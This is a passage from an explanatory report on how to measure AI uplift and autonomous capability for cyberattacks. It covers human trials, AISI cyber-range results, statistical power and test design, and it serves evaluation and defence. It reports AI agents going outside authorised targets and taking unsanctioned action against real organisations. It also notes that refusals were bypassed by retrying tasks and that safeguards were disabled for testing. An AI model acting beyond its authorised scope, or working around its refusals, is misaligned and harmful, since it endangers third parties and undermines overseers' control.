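The hour with AI always came second. Participants could apply what they had learned in the first hour, which would make the AI look more helpful than it was. Some may have been tired or late for a meeting, which would make it look less helpful. The researchers randomised which machine came first, so differences in difficulty between the machines shouldn't bias the result. Randomising which hour included AI would have dealt with the order effect too. Wan and colleagues listed several of these problems and cautioned that the trial could detect only large effects.

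Llama 3 models also ran alone against a different target 85 times, and every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. Because the targets differed, subtracting one result from the other does not give a valid residual. Still, people were clearly doing most of the work in 2024.

The Meta trial is evidence about one model that people used through a chat window for an hour, but later studies show that it is a poor guide to current models. Novices in Basque and colleagues' experiment made large gains, although on a different task. Aguirre and colleagues still found mostly insignificant gains for novices and technical users with 2025 chatbots, but Sperisen and colleagues then found that agents could solve the same challenges in under an hour.

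### The NeuroGrid competition

Competitions attract far more people than laboratory trials. In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box held NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 958 human-only teams with 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. Humans supervised the AI teams' agents, and no separate group of agents worked alone, so the contest can't show whether AI has replaced human operators.

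Of the 120 AI teams, 87 solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of the 958 human-only teams. Hack The Box also divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' solve rate for each challenge and averaged the ratios:

| Teams or challenges compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times |
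| Top 5% | 1.69 times |
| Very easy challenges | 2.40 times |
| Medium challenges | 3.89 times |
| Hard challenges | 2.97 times |

The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. No AI team solved three of the challenges.

Hack The Box interprets the narrowing ratio as evidence that the best human hackers already have most of the ability that AI supplies. That may be right, but the ratio would tend to narrow anyway as human solve rates rise, because no team can solve more than 100% of the challenges. If elite human-only teams solve 60%, a perfect score by AI teams is only 1.67 times as high. The gap in percentage points can even grow while the ratio shrinks. Solve rates of 16% for AI teams and 5% for human-only teams give a ratio of 3.2 and a gap of 11 points, while rates of 84.5% and 50% give a ratio of 1.69 and a gap of 34.5 points.

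The ranking also comes from the contest itself, so it doesn't measure how skilled people were beforehand. A team of novices with an excellent agent could have finished in the top 5%. To learn whether AI helps experts less than novices, Hack The Box would have needed to test participants without AI first and then group them by score.

Teams also chose whether to enter with AI. Those that did may have been more motivated, better funded or more experienced, and any of these could have raised their solve rate. With random assignment, any such differences between the groups would have been due to chance.

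The 36 to 32 result is weak evidence that the best people outperform the best AI teams, because there were eight times as many human-only teams. If both kinds of team were equally good, a human-only team would still win about 89% of the time. The winners also had a perfect score, so we can't tell how much better they might have done on harder challenges. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 3 teams solved every challenge in another of its contests in 2025 and 15 did so in 2026, though the challenges had changed.

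Published accounts disagree about whether AI teams were faster than human teams. Hack The Box's briefing says AI teams were 1.4 times faster overall and about 4 times faster in the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were slightly slower on average, and Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams. Hack The Box sells training in working with AI, which its report recommends, so an independent analysis of the raw results would be valuable.

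### Penetration testers with and without AI

*Beyond Automation* (November 2026), whose survey of penetration testers appears earlier, also included a controlled study that avoided some of these problems. The researchers recruited 40 people with penetration-testing experience and used CVs and project records to sort them into four levels, from some practical project work to extensive professional experience. They then paired people based on experience and prior use of language models, and randomly chose one member of each pair to receive AI.

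Each participant had eight hours to attack a simulated company network alone. The AI group used Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Experts scored each security weakness a participant demonstrated, giving more points for more serious ones. The researchers also ran the agent once without a human operator, with the same budget.

| | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone (one run) |
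|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses demonstrated | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Demonstrated a weakness inside the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Highest individual score | 158 | 135 | – |

Uplift was large, and a few outstanding individuals can't explain it, because the person with AI scored higher and found more weaknesses in 18 of the 20 pairs. However, the highest score came from someone without AI, which shows that a skilled person could beat both the agent and everyone who used it. This single result can't show that AI would have held that person back.

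The residual depends on which outcome the evaluator chooses. People with AI scored about 10 points lower on average than the agent alone, but they did much better at gaining access to the internal network. A company would probably worry more about its internal network, where an attacker could do greater damage, than about a long list of weaknesses in its outer systems.

One run of the agent is too few to show whether it can match people working with AI. If the agent alone could reach the internal network in 65% of attempts, as people with AI did, it would fail a single attempt 35% of the time. It would fail three in a row only about 4% of the time, so just two more runs could have made the evidence much stronger.

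Some of the human help required judgement about where to look. Working alone, the agent spent its time on a system that led no further. One participant saw the AI getting stuck on the same system and moved it to another, from which it reached the internal network. Other help may have required only persistence. When the AI told one participant that it had run out of options, the participant told it to continue, and it eventually got in. Another participant accepted a similar assessment and stopped. A scaffold could automatically tell the model to continue, so some of the residual might disappear without any improvement in the model.

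People who intervened more often tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.70. That doesn't prove intervening helped, because an attack that is going well may give people more decisions to make.

The AI also made people's attacks more alike. Of the 13 people with AI who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same system. Two people without AI found a different way in that nobody with AI managed to use. Experts may therefore give a group of attackers more ways in, which an average score doesn't capture. Defenders who close the route most people with AI used would still have to find the others.

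Fifteen of the 20 AI users also went outside the authorised targets at least once, compared with two of the 20 people without AI. This is a serious failure in professional testing, but some of it might advance a criminal's attack.

The sample was still too small to estimate what AI adds at each level of experience, since each group had only three people at the highest level. The human-only condition was also unusual, because 159 of the 167 survey respondents had used language models in penetration testing within the past year. People who had to give up their normal tools may have done worse than testers who had never relied on them, which would exaggerate the uplift.

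### Matching participants to the decision

Evaluators should recruit the people whose behaviour the decision depends on. If the decision assumes that attackers still need human skill, they should also recruit experts and test the agent on its own.

| Question behind the decision | Participants | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Will more people become capable of attacks? | Novices | With the AI and with what they can already get |
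| Will mid-level attackers move up? | Technical users | With AI, against experts without it |
| Will skilled attackers get faster or reach new targets? | Experts | With and without AI, on hard tasks |
| Do the best operators still add something? | Experts | With AI, against the same AI alone |

When a study detects no effect, that null result applies only to the skill tier tested. Basque and colleagues would have missed the novices' large gains if they had recruited only experts. A study that recruits only novices can just as easily miss gains among experts, because a task may be so hard that novices fail with or without AI, while an expert needs only one good suggestion to complete it.

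A significant gain in one tier and an insignificant gain in another don't prove that the tiers differ. Suppose novices gain 20 points and experts gain 10, each with a margin of error of 15 points. Only the novices' gain is statistically significant, but the difference between the tiers is 10 points with a margin of about 21, so the experts may have gained as much as the novices.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that the effect is negligible. To show that it is, evaluators should decide beforehand how large a gain would matter, then test enough people in the relevant tier to rule out a gain of that size. Doria and colleagues used the same logic when they set a one-point margin before concluding that an agent was no worse than the best people.

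## A worked example: the RAND trial and its repeat with AI agents

The two RAND studies mentioned earlier used the same hacking challenges. In the trial, chatbots gave people little measurable help, but an AI agent later solved all the challenges. The results are consistent because the trial measured uplift and the later test measured something close to autonomous performance.

### People with chatbots

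AISI commissioned the trial to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They gave a randomly chosen half access to AI. The participants were novices and technical users, so the trial provides no evidence about experts.

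The AI group used leading models of the time as chatbots: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours. The challenges formed three attack chains, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed a whole chain.

| | Novices | Technical users |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on the easiest chain | 18 points | 5 points |
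| Result on the harder chains | Nearly all failed, with or without AI | Nearly all failed, with or without AI |
| Speed with AI relative to speed without, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |

Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant, and neither were the speed ratios.

The speed ratios are also weak because they cover only people who finished. Random assignment makes the full AI and control groups comparable, but not the finishers within them. If AI helps some slow novices finish who would otherwise have failed, the AI group has more finishers but the average speed of its finishers drops, so the ratio understates how much AI helped.

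Novices gained most from the AI on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people basic skills or the motivation to carry on more than it helped them with every step. The pattern could also come from who reached the later questions. If people had to pass the early questions to reach the later ones, the novices who got there without AI would be the most able. Comparing them with a larger and, on average, less able group that got there with AI would understate how much the AI helps on late steps.

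Half of the AI group had at least one request refused by the model, and 40% of those people, or about a fifth of the group, needed three or more follow-ups. Some of these refusals may have depended on how people asked. At the university contest that Tang and colleagues studied, 91% of refusals and similar safeguard errors were in the chat logs of people with little AI experience, one of whom had asked directly for a target's social security number. Autonomous agents running the same models did not have this trouble. The RAND trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on, and an attacker with more practice, or with a downloadable model that refuses less, might have gained more.

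### What a trial of this size can detect

A statistically insignificant gain of 18 points could mean that chatbots barely help novices, or that they help a lot and the trial was too small to confirm it. *Statistical power* is the probability that a trial produces a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

When a trial compares two success rates, the smallest difference it can detect with 80% power is roughly

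d = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the typical success rate and n is the number of people in each group. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A difference has to reach 1.96 standard errors to count as significant at the usual 5% level. The true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the result to be significant at least four times in five.

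With 78 people in each group and a success rate near 50%, where chance variation is greatest, the standard error is 8 points and d is about 22 points. If half the participants are novices, each group has only 39 of them, and d for novices rises to about 32 points.

| True uplift | Power with 78 people per group | Power with 39 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10% | 7% |
| 10 points | 24% | 14% |
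| 18 points | 61% | 36% |
| 32 points | 98% | 81% |

If chatbots really raised novices' success rate by 18 points, a trial with 39 novices in each group would miss the effect almost two times out of three. The margin of error is about 22 points either way, so a smaller observed gap would not be statistically significant. An observed gap of 18 points would be consistent with anything from AI making novices slightly worse to AI adding 40 points.

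The comparison between the tiers is even less certain. Novices gained 13 points more than technical users, but with 39 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on that difference is about 31 points. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger estimate for novices may reflect the "skill-levelling" found in other studies, and they rightly call the evidence limited. The trial would have needed about 460 people in each group, more than 1,800 in all, to detect a 13-point difference between tiers with 80% power. About 120 novices per group would be enough to detect an 18-point uplift.

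*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends planning for this by naming the subgroups in advance and calculating the power of the comparisons between them. It also recommends reporting effect sizes with their margins of error instead of sorting results into significant and non-significant. For new claims about AI's effects, it sets a stricter significance level of 0.5%. A trial as large as RAND's would then have 80% power only for differences of about 29 points, or 41 points with half as many people. The stricter level makes false alarms less likely, but in a study of misuse, missing a real effect may be the more serious mistake.

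Researchers can gain statistical power by testing each person twice, once with AI and once without, as Wan and colleagues did at Meta. Able people tend to do well both times, so comparing each person with themselves removes some of the variation. If the correlation between each person's two results were 0.5, a trial of the same 157 people could detect a difference of about 11 points instead of 22. The researchers would need two equally hard chains and would have to randomise whether the AI came first or second, which the Meta team did not do. They would also need sixteen hours of each person's time if they kept RAND's limit.

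### When almost everyone fails

Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, so power calculations for a success rate near 50% don't apply to them. The results do rule out a large effect on completion. If none of 78 people complete a chain, their true success rate is very probably below 4%. The chatbots of 2025 did not make these participants capable of the harder attacks in eight hours.

But such a result doesn't rule out smaller differences that could still matter. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 0.1% to 1%, as in the earlier example of a million unskilled attackers. In about two out of five trials of this size, nobody in either group would succeed. If nobody in the control group succeeds, at least six people in the AI group must succeed for the difference to be significant, but the expected number of successes in that group is less than one.

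The completion rate can also stay near zero while people make much more progress. In a hypothetical chain of eight steps, for example, people without AI might have a 40% chance of passing each step they reach, and people with AI a 60% chance.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing each step | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of completing all eight | 0.07% | 1.7% |
| Average number of steps completed | 0.7 | 1.5 |

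AI more than doubles how far people get, but with 78 people in each group, about one person with AI and none without it would be expected to finish. A trial that recorded only completions would almost certainly miss the difference. Counting completed steps instead would detect it about nine times in ten.

Something like this may have happened in a biology trial from the same period. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes 153 novices who attempted a set of laboratory tasks with either an AI model or only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% (four people) completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the internet group, but the AI group probably made somewhat better progress through the intermediate steps.

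Romero-Severson and colleagues' advice to choose tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish therefore works only if some people with AI can finish them. Otherwise, evaluators should score the individual steps as well. RAND recommends concentrating measurement on bottleneck tasks, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Every step in the invented chain is equally hard. If one step instead stopped nearly everyone, an evaluator could start participants at that step and measure uplift with far fewer people.

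### The same challenges, given to an agent

After the trial, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges to Claude Code, using Anthropic's publicly available Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts were straightforward and contained no meaningful security knowledge. People stepped in only when a program stopped responding and left the agent waiting.

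On the harder chains, the two studies together provide these results:

| | Chatbots of 2025 | Claude Code with the 4.6 models |
|---|---|---|
| People alone (H) | Near zero | Near zero |
| People with AI (HA) | Near zero | Not measured |
| AI alone (A) | Not measured | Solved every chain, with slight human help |

This table can't be used to calculate a residual human contribution, because neither column has both HA and A. Subtracting the agent's success in 2026 from the participants' success in 2025 would not show that people make AI worse, since the participants did not have the AI used in 2026.

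*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports no trial of novices using the agent. Its conclusion depends on the assumption that novices would do about as well with Claude Code as RAND's researchers did. I think that is plausible, because the prompts required so little. But the researchers knew the challenges were solvable, and a novice who didn't might give up on an agent that had gone quiet. Novices might also interrupt the agent or send it in the wrong direction. RAND notes that some non-technical people may find installing and running Claude Code daunting, although chatbots can help with that.

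In at least one reported case, a real attacker with little skill breached 14 companies while AI agents did most of the work (Fadilpašić, 2026, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*). We can't estimate a success rate from one case because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed.

Because humans helped with hung processes, the agent was not strictly working alone. Restarting a stuck program takes no security skill, and a simple timer in the scaffold could probably do it. But if the agent would have failed without that help, its autonomous success rate was lower than the headline figure. Researchers could check this by logging each intervention and repeating the runs with an automatic restart.

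The agent's true success rate could also be below 100%, even though it solved every challenge. If it had made a single attempt at each of the three chains and succeeded every time, its true rate could still be as low as 37%. But its results on the harder chains are far too good to be luck if its real ability was close to that of the trial's participants.

### What changed between the studies

The obvious explanation for the contrast is that AI models improved. They did, but three other things changed as well.

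The trial used models from 2025, and the agent test used newer ones. AISI has good evidence that this difference matters by itself. When it compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated networks, each generation outperformed the one before with the same token budget.

**The interface.** People in the trial used chatbots, while Claude Code acted directly. At the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, contestants who relayed text by hand took a median of 23 seconds to reply with the output after the assistant suggested a command, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after reviewing them. An agent makes this relay unnecessary, and it doesn't get tired or leave out error messages.

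Tang and colleagues also ran three Claude models in four agents, so their contest is the best available evidence on how model and scaffold interact. The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each combination solved.

| Agent | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench's agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New York University's agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| A company's proprietary agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |

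The choice of agent changes the result by only two challenges with the weakest model, Haiku 3.5, but by nine with Sonnet 4.5. Similarly, a better model adds eight challenges in Claude Code but only two in Cybench's agent. The model and the interface each seem to help more when the other is good, so researchers can't attribute a fixed share of the improvement between the RAND studies to either one.

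Opus 4.1 was also one of the chatbots in RAND's trial. In Claude Code it solved 8 of the 17 contest challenges with no human help, so at least one of the trial's models could probably have done more as an agent than participants did with it through a chat window. How much more is uncertain, because the contest challenges were mostly single problems instead of long chains, and each agent had up to three attempts at them.

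Trial participants had to decide what to ask, whether to trust the answer and when to stop. In the agent test, the model made nearly all of those decisions. If the novices in the trial made them badly, handing them to the model would have raised the success rate even if the model was the same. At the contest, people with plenty of AI experience succeeded in 62% of their exchanges with the assistant, compared with 27% for people with little experience.

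A newer model might have learned part of the answer from its training data, which could have included a solution posted online or chats in which participants discussed the problems. There is no evidence that this happened, and the contest agents also did well on newly written challenges, so agents can succeed without prior exposure. Still, RAND could rule out prior exposure only by testing the agent on new chains of similar difficulty.

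Exposure can also happen during a test. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. They present this as a finding about attacks, since an agent could exploit a system that its owner had only partly repaired after an earlier break-in. It also distorts the measurement, because a run that starts from earlier progress isn't an independent attempt and will look faster and cheaper than a fresh one. Evaluators can avoid this by restoring the target to its original state before every run.

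### A design that separates the causes

To find out how much each change mattered, researchers would have to vary the model, the interface and the presence of a person separately. Two of the eight possible combinations are ruled out because a chatbot can't attack anything unless someone runs its commands, and a script that ran them would turn the chatbot into an agent. That leaves six combinations, plus a control group of people without AI.

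RAND's studies cover three of these seven conditions. The table below uses invented success rates for a hard chain to illustrate two possible explanations of what RAND observed.

| Condition | Did RAND test it? | If the model made the difference | If the interface made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | Yes | 1% | 1% |
| People with old model, chat | Yes | 2% | 2% |
| People with new model, chat | No | 65% | 5% |
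| People with old model, agent | No | 6% | 80% |
| People with new model, agent | No | 92% | 92% |
| Old model alone, agent | No | 4% | 75% |
| New model alone, agent | Yes, with slight help | 90% | 90% |

Both explanations fit the three conditions that RAND tested. If the model made the difference, the danger arrived with the 2026 models, and the trial gave a fair picture of what the 2025 models could do. If the interface made the difference, the 2025 models could already carry out these attacks, and anyone who tested them only as chatbots missed it.

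Running the old models as agents is the cheapest way to tell these explanations apart. The invented rates for that condition are 4% and 75%, so even ten runs would be enough to distinguish them. At RAND's price of under $20 for the whole set, fifty repeats of every challenge would cost less than $1,000 per model. Researchers would have to do this while the developers still offered the old models.

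The conditions that involve people cost far more to run, but only they can show whether a human still adds anything. In the table, people with the new agent succeed 92% of the time and the agent alone succeeds 90% of the time, a residual of 2 points. RAND's results would fit equally well with people succeeding only 60% of the time because they kept interrupting the agent.

Running the agent more times can reduce the number of people needed. Suppose people with the agent and the agent alone both succeed 70% of the time, and researchers want to rule out a residual of 10 points or more. With equal numbers of people and runs, they need about 260 of each for 80% power. With 1,000 runs, they need only about 150 people.

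The researchers should randomly assign people to conditions and test them all within the same months, with the same time limit. Everyone should work on new chains, and the researchers should fix the version of each model and score individual steps as well as completion. If the study includes experts, it needs enough of them for a separate comparison. The results of a single study would still apply only to its own chains, models and participants.

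It would also age quickly. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, the newer version of their interview study, point out that researchers can't easily rerun an uplift study on an updated model because they have to recruit people again. RAND's trial ended in January 2026, and its results were already out of date as a guide to current attackers when RAND published them on 28 May. The agent study, published four weeks later, describes what AI could do in April.

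A sensible compromise would be to run agents on the challenges whenever an important model comes out, and to repeat the human trial when the agents' results change a lot. The agent runs can show when the human trial's results are probably out of date, but they can't replace it.

### RAND's conclusions and the case for active defenders

RAND concluded from the trial that evidence of uplift across a whole attack was limited. It still recommended that AI developers avoid enabling new attackers, and that policymakers require developers to report how much uplift their models provide. It advised companies to keep patching known vulnerabilities and to prepare for more persistent attackers. This advice to companies follows from the onboarding result, which is suggestive at best, but patching is good advice regardless of that result.

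The agent study draws much stronger conclusions. Sperisen and colleagues write that hacking abilities out of reach for non-experts in 2025 are now broadly accessible. They also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". The agent results support the first claim for tasks like these, if novices can operate the agent about as well as the researchers did. The second claim extends the results from practice challenges with planted flaws to real systems, which may have no flaws that the agent can find. However, a criminal can try many companies and needs only a few to be vulnerable.

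Neither study appears to have attracted published criticism. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on others, and this limit applies to both studies. Results from RAND's three chains can't show how much AI helps people with, for example, tricking employees into revealing their passwords, or whether the agent that succeeded on those chains could do this too.

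RAND's most useful recommendation for future measurement is to test against active defenders. Tests on passive targets leave out any help that AI gives defenders and the attacker's risk of being detected. Every new agent may also soon solve all the passive challenges, and Sperisen and colleagues expect the same to happen with simulated networks that have no defenders.

AISI has reached a similar view and, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, is already building harder evaluations with active defences. These will cost more, and their results will be harder to compare because the attacker's success depends on the defenders' skill. Evaluators will have to choose and report a skill tier for the defenders as well as the attackers.

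## Testing whether an agent can complete an attack alone

To measure how often an AI agent succeeds alone, an evaluator gives it a target and a goal, then leaves it to work. The evaluator also chooses where the agent starts, how much it may spend and what counts as success. Each choice can make the agent look more or less capable than it is.

Three of AISI's cyber ranges are good examples. The Last Ones simulates a weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by AISI, estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the full 32-step attack. An earlier AISI estimate was nearer 14 hours, so the figure is rough. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI planted a route to the goal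 in both of these ranges, but not in the newest, a hardened network called Zero Energy.

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
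| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

### Fix the goal and the starting access

The agent's goal needs a clear end point, such as control of one named part of the network. If the agent only has to reach sensitive data, without copying it out or avoiding detection, its success rate will overstate how often it could carry out a real theft. If it has to take over the whole network when a criminal would be satisfied with one server, the test understates the threat.

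On The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the agent starts inside the network. Mythos Preview's success rate of 3 in 10 therefore covers only the rest of the attack. If attackers got in on half of their attempts, the success rate for the whole attack would be about 15%. Starting the agent inside is fine for studying what happens after a break-in, but it inflates an estimate of how often the agent could complete a whole attack. Closing off routes that a real attacker could use, such as deceiving an employee, lowers the estimate.

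A planted route also makes a range easier than a real network, because the evaluator has guaranteed that a solution exists. Without a planted route, failures are harder to interpret, because the network may have no way in that any attacker could find. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are informative only because two other models showed that the range could be solved.

### Decide what the prompt may reveal

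A prompt that lists the steps or names the weakness inflates the result, because the evaluator has done part of the agent's work. Even telling the agent that a way in exists helps it, by giving it a reason to continue when nothing seems to work. Zorz reports that the agents on Zero Energy received only their objective.

A badly written prompt can make a model fail a test it is able to pass. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI cautioned that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with different prompting, more time or more tokens.

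Evaluators can reduce the risk of relying on a bad prompt by trying several, but reporting only the best score tends to overstate the agent's success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time with each of five prompts. If the evaluator runs each prompt ten times, the best of the five will score about 47% on average, through luck alone. The evaluator should choose the prompt on one set of runs and measure the success rate on another, preferably on a different cyber range.

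### Set the scaffold and the token budget

Tests with small token budgets underestimate what an agent can do, most of all on long attacks. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who divided 100 million tokens equally among ten runs would therefore have seen no successes, while a single run with all 100 million would have given the agent a chance.

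AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run on that range, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit. Its success rate of 3 in 10 is therefore a lower bound on what it could achieve with more tokens. According to Zorz, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at that point, about half of the 12 successful runs would have failed.

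AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, each adding a little over 5 points. The trend must eventually flatten because no success rate can exceed 100%, but an evaluator who stops early can't tell at what budget that will happen.

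Irregular proposes using the *cost per success* to decide how large a token budget to give the agent. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. An attacker trying to save money would choose the budget where the cost per success is lowest, but an evaluator looking for the limit of a model's ability should use a larger budget.

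Attackers could easily afford the budgets in these tests, so the results don't overstate the threat on that account. A 100-million-token run on an AISI range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI estimates the cost at $1.19 with the downloadable DeepSeek V4-Pro, although that model made much less progress.

The scaffold can raise or lower the result. A basic one may lose earlier findings during a long run, so when AISI tested large budgets, it added a tool that condensed the agent's history. A scaffold tuned to one range may do well there and badly on others.

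### Decide whether safeguards are on

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). With safeguards on, a model that could finish the attack might refuse to start, and the evaluator would record a failure that understates its ability. However, disabling them means the test overstates what an ordinary customer could get the model to do.

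Whether to test with safeguards on or off depends on which attacker the evaluator is worried about. Results with safeguards on are more relevant to a criminal with a normal account, while results with them off are more relevant to someone who has stolen the model or found a reliable way past its refusals. For open-weight models, testing with safeguards off is nearly always appropriate, because anyone with the weights can often remove refusal training easily.

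Refusals can also vary from one attempt to the next. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI got past the refusals by retrying the same task a few times. With one attempt per task, AISI would have mistaken these refusals for inability. Evaluators should count refusals separately from other failures.

### Run repeated attempts

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. The 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would still produce a gap of three or more successes, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The later version also solved Cooling Tower, which the earlier one could not, so it probably did improve. AISI concludes that a new version of an existing model can change the estimate as much as a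 new release.

Evaluators can report either the agent's average success rate or the share of tasks it solved at least once. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59% on ten scenarios that each required a full attack, but that it succeeded at least once on nine of them. The "at least once" figure overstates the agent's reliability, while the average understates what a patient attacker could achieve by retrying. For example, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. On a real network, though, a failed first attempt might alert the defenders and make the second one harder.

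An evaluator also needs a rule for runs that never finish. Thesis9 reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy. Excluding that run gives 11 successes in 11 runs, with a 95% interval from about 72% to 100%. Counting it as a failure gives 11 in 12 and lowers the bottom of the interval to about 62%.

Excluding an interrupted run is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with how the run was going. But longer runs have more time to encounter a fault. If the agent's slowest runs are also the ones most likely to fail, excluding interrupted runs will remove too many runs that would have failed and inflate the success rate.

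### Score partial progress

As in trials with people, the number of completed steps is more informative than pass or fail when few runs reach the goal. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 completed steps. Its seven failed runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

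Step counts can mislead because they weight every step equally. If the hardest steps come last, an agent that completes 22 of 32 steps may have done much less than two thirds of the work, and the count then overstates how close the agent is to a full attack. The count can also understate progress if an agent finds a shortcut and skips steps that would have scored. Scoring is harder still on a network with no planted route, because the evaluator can't confidently list the necessary steps beforehand.

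On The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for one step or because it can't keep a long attack organised. Evaluators could investigate which applies by starting fresh runs at the step where the agent stalled. If the agent then gets past that step easily, the difficulty is the length of the attack.

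Where a model stalls affects what its failure shows. AISI found that the first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the failure provided no evidence about its skill at attacking industrial equipment.

### Inspect the logs

Finally, the evaluator has to check how the agent got its score. Cheating inflates the success rate, and faults in the test lower it. If a machine in the range crashes or a tool stops responding, the agent may fail at something it could have done. An evaluator who reads only the successful runs would catch the cheating but miss the faults, which would bias the corrected score downwards.

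These logs are far too long for people to read in full, so AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate and check their interpretation against the logs.

Evaluators can also use logs to find actions outside the test. In 2026, AISI compared an existing range with a new one in 122 runs across seven models, and found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action aimed at real people and organisations. Such action may cause harm, and an agent that gets outside help this way is also no longer attempting the task the evaluator meant to measure.

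### Zero Energy

Zorz reports that AISI built the Zero Energy range with the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and whose network has separate corporate, management and research parts. The agents started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials for the company's systems. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part.

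| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

Both Astra models did original security research during the runs, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had never seen agents do this on its ranges. The research is important evidence about autonomy because the agents had no planted route to recognise from earlier exercises. AISI says the results support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability.

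Press coverage, such as Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), focused on the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months people needed to design, build and secure the range. As Thesis9 points out, that compares building a test with passing it, and it provides no evidence about how fast human attackers would be.

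Several conditions made the range different from a real company's network:

| Condition | Probable effect on the success rate, compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
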